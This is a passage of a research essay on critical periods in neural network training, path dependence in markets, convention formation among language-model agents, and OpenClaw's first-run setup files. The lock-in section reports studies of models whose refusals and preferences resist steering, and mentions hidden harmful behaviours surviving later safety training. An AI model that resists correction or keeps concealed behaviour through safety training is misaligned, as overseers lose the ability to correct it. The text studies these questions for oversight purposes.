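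When the blur ended within about the first 40 epochs, the networks largely recovered. When it lasted beyond 40 to 60 epochs, the damage was severe and lasting, with up to three times as many errors as a network that had never seen a blurred picture. A second experiment fixed the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and little or none when it came late. This experiment is close to the crossed test's comparison of early and late exposure.

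Their explanation relies on the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. They tracked its total,

tr(F) = E ‖∇_w log p_w(y | x)‖²

where x is a picture, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions p, w stands for the weights, and E is an average over pictures and labels. The gradient ∇ measures how much the log-probability of the label would change with a small change in the weights. If the total is large, small changes to the weights alter the predictions a good deal.

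This total rose steeply in the early epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slightly. The harm from a short spell of blur followed nearly the same curve. In networks trained on clear pictures, the middle layers held most of the information. After 100 epochs of blur, the top layers held most of it, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the pictures became clear. Networks switched to clear pictures earlier could shift some of the information back to the middle layers. Achille and colleagues concluded that networks lose the ability to redistribute information among their layers, much as brains lose the ability to rewire. The close match between the two curves can't establish that one causes the other.

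Achille and colleagues inferred that a falling learning rate could not explain the critical period. The learning rate sets how far each step of training moves the weights, and trainers usually start with a high rate and lower it as they go. A network that first sees clear pictures late in training therefore has to learn from them in small steps. But when they repeated the experiment with a constant rate of 0.001, the damage appeared again, over a longer time scale. It also appeared with a different optimization method.

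### A race that the early starter wins

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for critical periods in the simplest networks that might show them. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. Researchers can describe its learning with equations, and it lacks many of the suspected causes of critical periods, such as units that stop responding.

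Their first network had two parallel pathways, like a pair of eyes, and a constant learning rate. Blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs permanently left the other with all the features of the task. A block of the same length in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect. This happened because training changes weights in response to errors, and once one pathway has learned a feature well enough to remove the error, the other has nothing left to learn from. When the researchers also disabled one feature in the open pathway, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature, as the closed eye did in Guillery's kittens.

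These networks gave the same overall answers whichever pathway did the work, so a second experiment tested performance. The network had to fill in the missing numbers in a 100 × 100 table. It trained first on a table built from ten underlying patterns and then on one built from five. Long training on the first table made networks of two or three layers worse at the second than networks that started fresh, and more layers meant more damage. (A single layer showed no effect, but a single layer can't fill in missing numbers in the first place.)

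Depth matters because of how patterns grow. If σ is the strength of a pattern in a network with D layers, its growth from a small start follows

dσ/dt = D · σ^(2 − 2/D) · g

where g is the pull from the remaining error. With one layer the exponent is zero, so a pattern's present strength makes no difference to its growth. With three layers the exponent is 4/3, and a pattern that is twice as strong as another grows about two and a half times as fast under the same pull. Early leads therefore widen, and they widen more in deeper networks.

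The damage depended on how much data the network had in later training. With 2,000 known numbers in the table, many solutions fit, and the network settled on one that was still influenced by the first task. With 4,000, it found the right solution without any special treatment, no matter how long it had trained on the wrong table.

### Raising the learning rate again

Achille and colleagues had tested whether the damage needs a falling learning rate, but drew no conclusion about whether a higher rate could undo it. Pawlak tested this in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (October 2025). He first reproduced the original experiment with ResNet-18, a common type of network, and found the same qualitative pattern, with accuracy about one percentage point lower throughout. He then repeated the experiment, but reset the learning rate to its starting value when he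 switched to clear pictures. The gap between these networks and those trained on clear pictures from the beginning almost closed.

The learning rate schedule makes this less surprising. The rate began at 0.1 and fell by 3% each epoch, so after n epochs it was 0.1 × 0.97ⁿ. A network that switched to clear pictures after 60 epochs of blur learned from them at 16% of the rate an unimpaired network had used at the same point in its 160 clear epochs. After 140 epochs of blur, the figure was 1.4%. Both networks trained on the same number of clear pictures, as the original design required, but each picture could change the impaired one far less. The schedule also helps explain why late blur did so little harm, since by then the training steps were too small for anything to change the network much.

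Pawlak found that restarting at a higher learning rate gave a better final result. When he restarted at 0.001 after only 20 or 40 epochs, which was below the scheduled rate, the gap widened. This could reconcile his results with the damage Achille and colleagues found at a constant rate. Their constant rate was also 0.001, a fiftieth of the initial rate in their main experiment, and it may have been too low throughout for the network to leave the solution it had reached on blurred pictures. If so, the damage doesn't require a falling rate, and a high rate is still an effective remedy.

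So the window depended partly on the training schedule. The researchers had chosen a schedule that made the network steadily harder to change, and a different one kept it correctable for much longer. This weakens the original paper's claim that no amount of further training can overcome the damage. If the schedule is what closes a window, overseers can make the network easier to change again whenever they find a fault, though this has drawbacks. They must intervene before a deadline only if the window closes because of some deeper change in the network as it ages.

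The result has limits. The gap for blurred pictures almost closed, but the schedule may not explain the small effect that remained. The linear networks had critical periods even at constant learning rates, for other reasons. Pawlak tested one type of network on one small collection of pictures. A high learning rate also changes the weights more broadly, so a trainer who raises it to remove one fault may disrupt things that were working.

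Damage was harder to repair when it affected only part of the task. When Pawlak blurred only some of the ten classes, the network later confused those classes with the ones it had always seen clearly, and resetting the learning rate helped less. This is the paper's most worrying result for oversight, because overall accuracy could stay high and hide a fault that was also harder to fix.

### Early exposures that leave no mark

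Timing is only part of the explanation. The two studies of image classifiers tried a wide range of early material, and some of it did no lasting harm however long it was used.

| What the network trained on first | Lasting loss of accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures turned upside down | Little or none | Achille and colleagues |
| Clear pictures with shuffled labels | Little or none | Achille and colleagues |
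| Pictures with altered brightness | None | Pawlak |
| Pictures with fog, frost or motion blur | Under 2 points | Pawlak |
| Coarse pixels or heavy JPEG compression | Over 2 points | Pawlak |
| Random noise in place of pictures | Some, but less than from blur | Achille and colleagues |
| Only 1,000 clear pictures | More than from the corrupted pictures | Pawlak |

Upside-down pictures still have edges and textures, so a network trained on them builds the middle layers it will need and only has to relearn what the shapes mean. Noise contains nothing to learn, but blurred pictures did more harm because a network can learn to sort them fairly well by color and outline, and it then keeps using that method, which ignores detail. Similarly, the monkeys with both eyes closed kept more balanced vision than those with one eye closed. In both cases, a workable substitute did more lasting damage than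 having nothing to work with.

The last row concerns warm-starting, in which training begins on part of the data and continues on all of it. The 1,000 pictures were sound, but there were so few that the network fit them too closely. Resetting the learning rate removed this gap. Launching on a handful of repetitive tasks could similarly harm a model that trained on them, even if every task was sound.

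### The lock-in phase hypothesis

These classifiers are far from the language models inside agents. Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, apply the idea to language models directly. Today's models readily take on whatever character a prompt asks for. Amaral and Aschheim propose that more capable ones will pass through a phase in which their goals, refusals and preferences become stable and hard to steer, much as a teenager's personality settles. They give four criteria for it:

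1. The model's behavior stays the same when users rephrase requests, swap roles or make mild attempts to get around its rules.
2. Its internal features change little after small amounts of further training.
3. In models that route each piece of text to specialized subnetworks, the routing becomes consistent.
4. Reversing its preferences takes large changes to the weights or damages its abilities.

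Only the fourth criterion amounts to lock-in as defined earlier. The first three describe stability, which might still be cheap to undo.

For evidence, they trained four small models, with one to eight billion weights, to behave like a "Cautious Scientist" and tested each at several points along the way. Their main measure was how consistently a model refused under a fixed set of prompts designed to steer it:

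RE = 1 − 2 × (average of |pₛ − p̄|)

where pₛ is the probability that the model refuses under prompt s and p̄ is the average over all the prompts. A score of 1 means that the prompts make no difference. The formula measures uniformity, however, so a model that never refused anything would also score 1.

The scores changed quickly. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then drifted back toward its starting level by step 75, even though training on the same character continued. In a Llama model with three billion weights, it rose from about 17% to over 80%. Part of that rise may be due to disclaimers, which the model was adding much more often at the peak. The smallest model's refusals peaked, fell sharply and partly recovered. The largest model had only five usable checkpoints.

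Amaral and Aschheim conclude that consolidation is rapid and distinct from smooth drift. Their data support rapid change fairly well but offer much weaker support for consolidation, because a trait that fades within 75 steps has not consolidated, and the experiment did not try to train the new character away. Each model had also already been through instruction training and was exposed to the character at only one point, so the results can't separate the effects of early and late exposure.

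The paper's predictions are more useful than its evidence, because other researchers could prove them wrong. One prediction is that more than 80% of the original shift in a consolidated trait will remain after further training on unrelated tasks. Another is that, past some point, each further step in reversing a preference will reduce the model's general ability more than the step before. If reversal continues to cause little loss of ability, the hypothesis is wrong on the point that matters most for correction.

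### When to intervene during training

Amaral and Aschheim recommend that developers watch for signs of consolidation during training and, when several appear together, test the model harder, consider pausing, and keep earlier versions for rollback. That advice assumes that intervening early takes less effort, but the evidence they review is mixed. In some experiments, hidden harmful behaviors survived later safety training. In others, later training easily overwrote a model's default good character. If both results hold in general, an early safety intervention might neither prevent later harm nor last by itself.

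Work on image classifiers offers a clearer precedent for the effect of timing. Kleinman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Aditya Golatkar and others on regularization, a family of techniques that discourage a network from merely memorizing its examples. Regularization improved performance on new examples mainly when trainers applied it early in training, and it mattered little near the end. This result does not necessarily carry over to safety training, because regularization influences which solution a network finds, whereas much safety training adds particular behaviors to an already competent model.

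A direct test would insert the same safety examples at different points in a language model's training and follow each insertion with the same amount of ordinary training. Otherwise the late examples would have an advantage, because less training would follow to weaken their effect. The experimenter would also have to control for the learning rate at each insertion, since the effect of larger updates could be mistaken for an effect of early timing. Finally, she would try to train the behavior out again and record how much training that took, because a behavior that appears more reliably after early training could still be as easy to remove as one learned later.

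### Agents whose weights keep changing

Most deployed agents do not change their weights, so none of this evidence applies directly to them. Notes and saved procedures have no learning rate, and if they did produce a sensitive period, an overseer could not estimate its length from the results in kittens or classifiers.

The evidence does apply when a company keeps training the model after launch. It might retrain its agent's model every month on transcripts of the agent's own work. The first month's transcripts, with their hurried owner and untested code, would then alter the model itself, and clearing the agent's memory would no longer remove the effect. The company also chooses the learning rate. If it lowers the rate from month to month, as usually happens within a single training run, it will create a sensitive period, whether or not it means to.

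The prediction is that the same exposure has a larger lasting effect early than late. For an agent that keeps training, the experimenter should run the crossed test twice, once with a falling learning rate and once with a constant rate high enough to keep the model learning. A difference that appears only under the falling rate would come from the learning-rate schedule, and the company could remove it by changing the schedule. If the early exposure still has a larger effect at a constant rate, the experimenter should raise the rate, train both agents on the careful owner's work, and measure how much of the early effect remains.

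## Keyboards, song charts and agents' naming conventions: how early leads grow or fade

In Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks, the pathway that learned first could end up handling the whole task. Economists have studied similar competition between products since the 1980s. A product's early lead can grow without any receptive period, because each person who chooses the product may give the next person a reason to choose it too.

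### Ten blue balls, early and late

The simplest model of such a race is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same color, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the second draw rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each color, a red draw raises the chance of red on the next draw only to 50.5%.

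Red's share of the urn eventually settles, but it may settle at any value between 0 and 100%. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, all these values are equally likely. Red's expected long-run share equals its current share, because the chance of adding a red ball also equals that share, so the new balls have on average the same mix as the old ones.

Suppose an overseer wants less red and has ten blue balls to add. If she adds them at the start, the urn holds 1 red ball and 11 blue ones, and red's expected long-run share falls from 50% to about 8%. If she waits for 100 draws and then finds 76 red balls and 26 blue ones, the same ten balls lower red's expected share only from about 75% to 68%. In general, adding k blue balls to an urn of N balls lowers red's expected share p by

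p × k / (N + k)

which shrinks as the urn fills but never reaches zero. The different starting shares hardly matter here. Had the 102 balls been evenly split, the late correction would have lowered red's share by 4.5 points, compared with 42 points at the start.

The urn therefore has a sensitive period but no critical period. Adding blue balls can still bring red down to 8% after 100 draws, but it takes 810 of them instead of ten. If an overseer can add 50 blue balls and wants only an even split, her correction window is still open after 100 draws. After 1,000 draws in the same proportions, she would need about 490.

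### How QWERTY got ahead

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used a version of this urn to explain why typewriter and computer keyboards have the letters QWERTY in their top row. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's type bars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. Because they hit the paper out of sight beneath the carriage, she might not notice a jam until she lifted the carriage and found a string of repeated letters. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row, which then had all the letters a salesman needed to type TYPE WRITER.

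At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rivals were selling machines without the troublesome typebars. One rival layout, the Ideal, had ten letters in its home row that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

In David's account, touch typing appeared in the late 1880s as a method for the Remington keyboard, and a machine became worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY, so the system became cheaper to use as it spread. Typists also found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers found it increasingly easy to change their keyboards, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Software developers who build around one language model's habits may create a similar dependence.

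According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favored another. A gauge can also outlast all the equipment originally built for it, because companies replace equipment piece by piece and each new piece has to fit the rest.

QWERTY was about fifteen years old before its lead began to matter much. A better keyboard would have had only a few thousand machines to displace in 1880, but by 1900 professional typists had trained on QWERTY. The decisive period started when typists and offices began to respond to one another's choices. An agent's sensitive period, if it has one, might also start some time after launch, when people or other agents begin to build on its work.

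### A lead that wins over people who dislike the leader

In the urn, the next choice depends only on the mix of earlier ones. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave the choosers tastes of their own. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and the rest (type S) prefer B, but both types also value a technology more when more people have adopted it. For a type R buyer, the payoffs are

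A: a + r·n_A  B: b + r·n_B

where a and b are the technologies' values to her before anyone else adopts them, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value each earlier adopter adds. She gives up her preferred technology when

n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

Suppose buyers of each type value their preferred technology at an extra $10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds $1 to its value. As long as neither technology leads by more than ten buyers, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead wanders like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Once one technology gets 11 ahead, every later buyer chooses it. Reaching that lead takes 121 purchases on average, and even someone who knew all the payoffs could not predict which technology would win.

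In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such an outcome. In the example, a subsidy of just over $1 wins back a buyer who naturally prefers B when A leads by 11, but it takes more than $500 when A leads by 510.

Arthur's model also differs from the urn in how it responds to a partial correction. In the urn, adding ten blue balls late lowers red's expected share slightly but permanently. In Arthur's model, if an overseer cuts A's lead from 60 buyers to 20, every new buyer still chooses A and the lead grows back. The cut has a lasting effect only if it brings the lead down to ten or fewer.

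Feedback can also shrink an early lead. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because the best dam sites are used first. Two technologies of this kind tend to share the market, since each becomes less attractive as its use grows.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David wrote that competition had driven the industry to the "wrong system." He relied partly on wartime US Navy experiments, which had suggested that an employer who retrained typists on August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard could recover the cost within ten days. The story spread widely, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) mentions a Harvard Law Review article that used the keyboard to support the idea that luck determines who wins and loses.

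The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), re-examined the typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Apple's advertising in the 1980s promised that Dvorak would make typing 20 to 40% faster, but ergonomists who compared the two layouts found a difference of about 2 to 6%. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025) also calls QWERTY's inferiority a misconception. The case that made path dependence famous is therefore weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad products, although it may still show how a standard spreads.

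Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), then separated three claims that people often run together:

- *First-degree path dependence* does no harm. A boy parts his hair on the left one morning and keeps doing so for life, and the right would have been no better.
- *Second-degree path dependence* leads to regret, but nobody could have known better at the time of the choice.
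- *Third-degree path dependence* leads to an outcome that people could have avoided or could still improve, given what they know and what it would cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider the third degree rare, because anyone who sees a better path can often profit by steering others onto it. Arthur's 1989 article gives an example in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, although B is worth more than A once many people use it. Shortsighted adopters all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could subsidize the first adopters and recover the money later. With 100 expected adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on this, while an owner of A could spend only 1,450.

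Their main historical example is the contest between two videotape formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, and in the summer of 1977 the electronics company RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax despite Sony's head start, because buyers wanted to record whole films and football games more than they wanted a small cassette.

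David (1997) argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that this taxonomy was of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. The two sides differ mainly over whether markets remain in states that it would be profitable to leave. Lock-in as defined earlier doesn't depend on the answer. The householder with the crooked paving is locked in, but Liebowitz and Margolis wouldn't call that a failure if straightening it would cost more than it was worth. Their remedy also requires an owner who would gain from the better outcome. A single agent usually has such an owner, but habits that arise among agents belonging to different people may not.

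### Eight histories of the same songs

The typewriter market happened only once, so nobody can observe how often QWERTY would have won. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), ran a small market several times. They invited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

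Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality still mattered, if quality means popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

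Two years later, Salganik and Watts reversed the chart partway through their experiment, giving the least popular song the download count of the most popular, and so on. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that among 12,207 participants, most of these false leads became real over time.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reached a different conclusion from some of the same data. He pointed out that people can follow a crowd without following it closely enough to keep it going. If 95% of earlier people chose the worse of two songs, the next people must choose it at least 95% of the time, or its share will fall. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose it on their own, and that each person's chance of choosing it is halfway between 15% and its current share. The next people choose it 55% of the time. Its share then falls, so their successors choose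 it less often still, and the share drifts down toward 15%.

When van de Rijt checked older experiments against this rule, the crowd's influence was real but too weak in every one. His examples include these:

| What participants did | Earlier choices for the favored option | Later choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the length of lines after hearing only wrong answers | 100% | 37% |
| Did the same after hearing one correct answer | 87.5% | 9% |
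| Guessed which urn a ball came from after mostly wrong guesses | 90% | 77% |
| Signed a petition with over a million signatures or one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Rated a wine tainted with vinegar above an untainted one | 88% | 17% |

In the upside-down chart, too, the worse song's advantage shrank in all 20 pairs where the reversal had favored it. The false leads attracted extra downloads, but they were fading when the experiment stopped. In the original music market, the average rank correlation between a song's popularity and its quality rose from 0.63 in the first half of the first experiment to 0.78 in the second half, when van de Rijt could have expected at most about 0.79. The correlation fell in one of the second experiment's eight worlds.

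Van de Rijt ran a longer experiment to follow a correction to its end. It used seven choices between two options, such as two pictures or two pieces of music. He gave the less popular option about 93% of the starting votes by inventing 100 to 138 votes for it and seven to nine for the other. In an urn with the same starting counts, the expected share of red would stay at 93%. Only about half of the first 100 people chose the option with the fake lead, and after about 3,500 people the other option was ahead in all seven cases.

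The lead did last in two of the seven cases when he showed each newcomer only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the program recorded it as the newcomer's choice too. The better option lost because most people never got to choose it. An agent is in a similar position when its harness loads only some of its records, since it can't choose a saved procedure it never sees.

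### When a narrow majority is enough

Influence can also be strong enough to sustain a lead without hiding the alternatives. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, noticed that people's choices often jump when an option moves from just behind to just ahead. Call this jump M, and call d the gap between the two options when they are equally popular. If 55% of people choose the better option in a tie and 45% choose the worse one, d is 10 points. When the worse option moves just ahead, the chance of choosing it rises by half the jump:

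(1 − d)/2 + M/2

When M is larger than d, this is above 50%, so a narrow accidental majority can sustain itself without becoming a large one. The worse option could settle at 55%, for example.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 choices from three earlier experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial for 27 of the 28 choices where M was larger than d, but for only 5 of the other 29. Some trials had only 100 participants, so a few of these majorities might have reversed later.

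In one of the experiments, participants learned whether Democrats or Republicans had so far agreed more often with a political statement, but not by how much. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more in at least one trial. A one-point lead had the same influence as a fifty-point lead because participants couldn't tell them apart. A harness that shows an agent only the top-ranked record similarly hides how close the second one came.

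### Agents that settle on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether groups of language models form conventions as people do. In the experiment, 24 agents running the same model play a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent sees only its last five turns, including its partners' choices and the scores. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a group or asks the group to agree.

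The agents still agreed on a letter. At first several letters were about equally popular, then one quickly took over. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. An older model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds as the smaller groups, and agents also reached agreement when they had 26 letters to choose from.

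In a version of this game with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents whose first choice matched their partner's kept that letter more than 99% of the time. After a mismatch, agents switched to their partner's letter about 97% of the time. One agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input, and every match makes the leading letter more likely to appear again.

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, and which ones depended on the model. If chance alone picked the winner, each letter would have won about equally often. The imbalance appeared even with models that had no preference on their first turn. With an empty memory, for example, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to even to count as a bias.

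The bias appeared on the third turn, so testing one fresh agent before launch would not have revealed it. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. When Flint Ashery and colleagues swapped the letters in that history, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the eight most likely two-turn histories, the chance of choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then met M more often, and the small difference grew.

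### Chance or the model's leaning

When models favor one letter, the group's history may not affect which letter wins. If M wins every time, early events only affect how soon it wins. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes later work by Flint and others, who simulated much larger groups. They measured how often each model chose each word for a given recent history, then had simple programs choose words with those probabilities. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same method and reports that the simulated games closely match games played by the models themselves.

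In small groups, chance could decide which word won. As the groups grew, chance differences averaged out and the word the model favored won more often. Above a certain size, it won every time the group reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

Launch conditions can still matter. In some cases, a large group already using the losing word would have kept using it, even though no group that started from scratch ever settled on it. A developer who launched every agent with examples of that word might therefore create a lasting convention that would never have arisen on its own. For large groups, the instructions and examples that all the agents share may matter much more than the few random choices of the first hour.

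### What it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to change conventions. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one letter, then introduced agents that always used the other letter. The whole group switched if there were enough of these committed agents, but remained mixed if there were too few.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. In one group of 48 agents running Llama 3, a single committed agent (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker letter. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took a majority of 67%. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%.

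Newer models don't resemble people more closely. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the naming game. In one run, six committed agents, a quarter of the population, completely replaced a convention within 162 interactions. But the researchers could estimate a threshold for only seven of the models, and none of those thresholds fell in the human range of 21 to 25%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also cautions that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. Researchers therefore have to measure the threshold for each model and convention instead of relying on studies of people.

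The urn and the naming game also differ in how time affects an early lead. Every ball stays in the urn, so a late correction has to outweigh the whole history. An agent in the naming game sees only its last few turns, so once all the agents have used M for five turns, their memories look the same as they would after five thousand. A convention in this game can be very hard to overturn, but it doesn't get harder with age. An agent that keeps all its notes would be more like the urn, as long as the old notes still influence what it does.

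### Testing whether a small difference grows

In long-running agents, small differences at launch should grow only where an agent's output feeds back into its input. An experimenter could test this prediction with programming agents that can use either of two equally good testing libraries. She would put an example project in each agent's folder at launch, using the first library for half of the agents and the second for the rest. The agents would otherwise be identical.

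She then runs them under two harnesses. One restores the launch folder after every session, so the agent always sees the same example and never its own earlier work. The other leaves each finished project in the folder. The gap between the two groups of agents should be about the same after 50 sessions as after five under the first harness. It could widen only under the second. A program has to supply the tasks, because a human owner might start asking by name for a library the agent had used, and the agent's earlier work would then influence later sessions even with the folder restored.

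Feedback allows an early lead to grow but doesn't guarantee it, as the song charts show. The experimenter can predict whether a lead will grow without waiting for 50 sessions. She makes copies of an agent's folder containing ten finished projects, of which two, five or eight use the first library, and counts how often the next project uses it. If agents that see eight such projects use the library more than 80% of the time, its lead should grow, but if they use it 65% of the time, the lead should shrink.

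She can also test whether the timing of a correction matters by rewriting five of an agent's past projects to use the other library, after session 10 for some agents and after session 45 for others. If the agent sees its whole folder, the later correction should have less effect. If the harness shows it only the five most recent projects, and those are the ones she rewrites, the two corrections should work equally well.

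## OpenClaw's first-run setup, and an experiment in reversing an agent's self-description

The agents in the naming game started with empty memories and worked out a convention among themselves. A personal agent also starts with an empty memory, but its owner usually gives it a name, a manner and some rules on the first day. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's device and talks through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, has a scripted conversation for setting these. The conversation happens once, and the agent then deletes the script, so it is a natural place to look for an agent's equivalent of a founding.

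### What a new workspace contains

When OpenClaw first starts, it creates a folder called the workspace and puts starter files in it. The current version of OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping* lists five of them, and *Agent workspace* explains what they are for.

| File | What it holds | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
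| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's lasting preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, manner ("vibe"), emoji and picture | From the first conversation on |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | The script for the first conversation | First run only |

There is no memory folder yet. As the agent works, it writes a daily log and can keep a separate file of facts and decisions to remember for longer. All the files are plain text, and *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, a Northeastern University group that runs several of these agents, notes that an agent can edit any of them. The starter text of SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to revise that file and a request to tell the user when it does.

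OpenClaw advises owners to keep operating rules in AGENTS.md and to use SOUL.md for voice and stance. The starter SOUL.md doesn't quite follow this advice, since it also has rules about privacy and sending messages.

### The first conversation, before and after a rewrite

Steinberger (2025) introduced a conversational first run in *BOOTSTRAP.md* on December 21, 2025, so that new agents would start "with spark, not corporate drone energy." The project took the name OpenClaw about six weeks later, according to the code history Willison published.

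In the earlier version of OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, the agent starts by asking who it is and who the user is. The two choose the agent's name, kind of creature, manner and emoji, which the agent records in IDENTITY.md. It puts the user's name, preferred form of address and time zone in USER.md. Then they open SOUL.md and discuss what matters to the user, how the agent should behave and what it should not do. Finally, the agent offers to connect messaging apps.

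The later version of OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* is narrower and puts work first. If the user's first message asks for something real, the agent is to do it completely before any introductions, because the setup is "a ritual, not a gate." The conversation then has four steps:

1. The agent asks what the user would like to call it, and may not suggest a name.
2. It offers one line describing its manner, which the user can veto or adjust once, and picks an emoji.
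3. If it can generate images, it offers four portraits to choose from.
4. It offers to install either a minimal or a fuller set of add-ons, based on apps that OpenClaw found during installation. It may install a third-party skill only if the user asks for that particular one.

After the user chooses or skips a portrait, the agent writes its name, manner and emoji into IDENTITY.md and copies the line about its manner into SOUL.md, so that it can read them later. It also runs a command that registers the same identity with OpenClaw, so that messaging apps display it.

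The later script has no step for discussing boundaries and doesn't ask the agent to fill in USER.md. Users choose a name and a tone, but the agent's conduct is left to the default text unless they bring it up. The earlier script let users set rules for conduct before the agent had done any work.

Both versions end with the agent deleting BOOTSTRAP.md. If the agent doesn't, OpenClaw removes the file once the workspace looks configured, meaning that SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md or USER.md differs from its starter text or that a memory folder exists. After that, OpenClaw doesn't recreate the file. This is meant to make the setup run only once. An agent that found the file again in its tenth week would read that it had just woken up with no memory, and might replace a name and manner that its owner was used to.

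This rule could occasionally end the setup before it begins. For example, a user's first message might ask the agent to compare two insurance policies, and the agent might save a note about the work in a new memory folder. OpenClaw would then treat the workspace as configured, although nobody has chosen a name or a manner for the agent. The agent would carry on with the default soul file, and its first task would have shaped its stored state more than the setup ritual did.

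An agent's first conversation may be with another agent instead of a person. Bau Lab's agent Flux, for example, began in a conversation with Ash, another agent in the group.

### Defaults from the month of launch

The default text matters more when the owner settles less on the first day, and the defaults have changed. The earlier version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* instructed the agent to ask, when in doubt, before acting externally, such as by emailing or posting in public. The later version instructs it to do fully what the user asks, and to check before public or outbound actions that nobody asked for. If an owner writes "sort out a table for Friday" and the agent drafts an email to a restaurant, the earlier wording gives the agent a reason to ask before sending it. Under the later wording, the agent could reasonably treat the email as part of the request.

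According to OpenClaw's release notes, an update gives new workspaces more direct default guidance but leaves personalized files unchanged. This is sensible because overwriting those files would erase the owners' choices. But the first conversation adds to SOUL.md, so any agent that completed the setup has a personalized file and keeps its older guidance after an update. Two agents with the same model and the same version of OpenClaw can therefore have different rules about sending email because they started in different months.

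Stinchcombe found something similar in industries, which kept the form typical of the era in which they arose. OpenClaw's case has a much simpler explanation than imprinting, though. The harness loads the old sentence into every session as an instruction, and the owner can end its influence by pasting in the new one.

The soul file seems to affect behavior. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed agents with different configured personalities on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and shows sample posts in which each stayed in character. Samples chosen to illustrate a point are weak evidence of how often that happens. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes the opposite tendency within a long session, where the growing context gradually shifts an agent from its specified character toward generic answers. If that is typical, a self-description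 affects behavior most just after the harness loads it, and the harness must keep reloading it for the effect to last months.

### What an owner can redo

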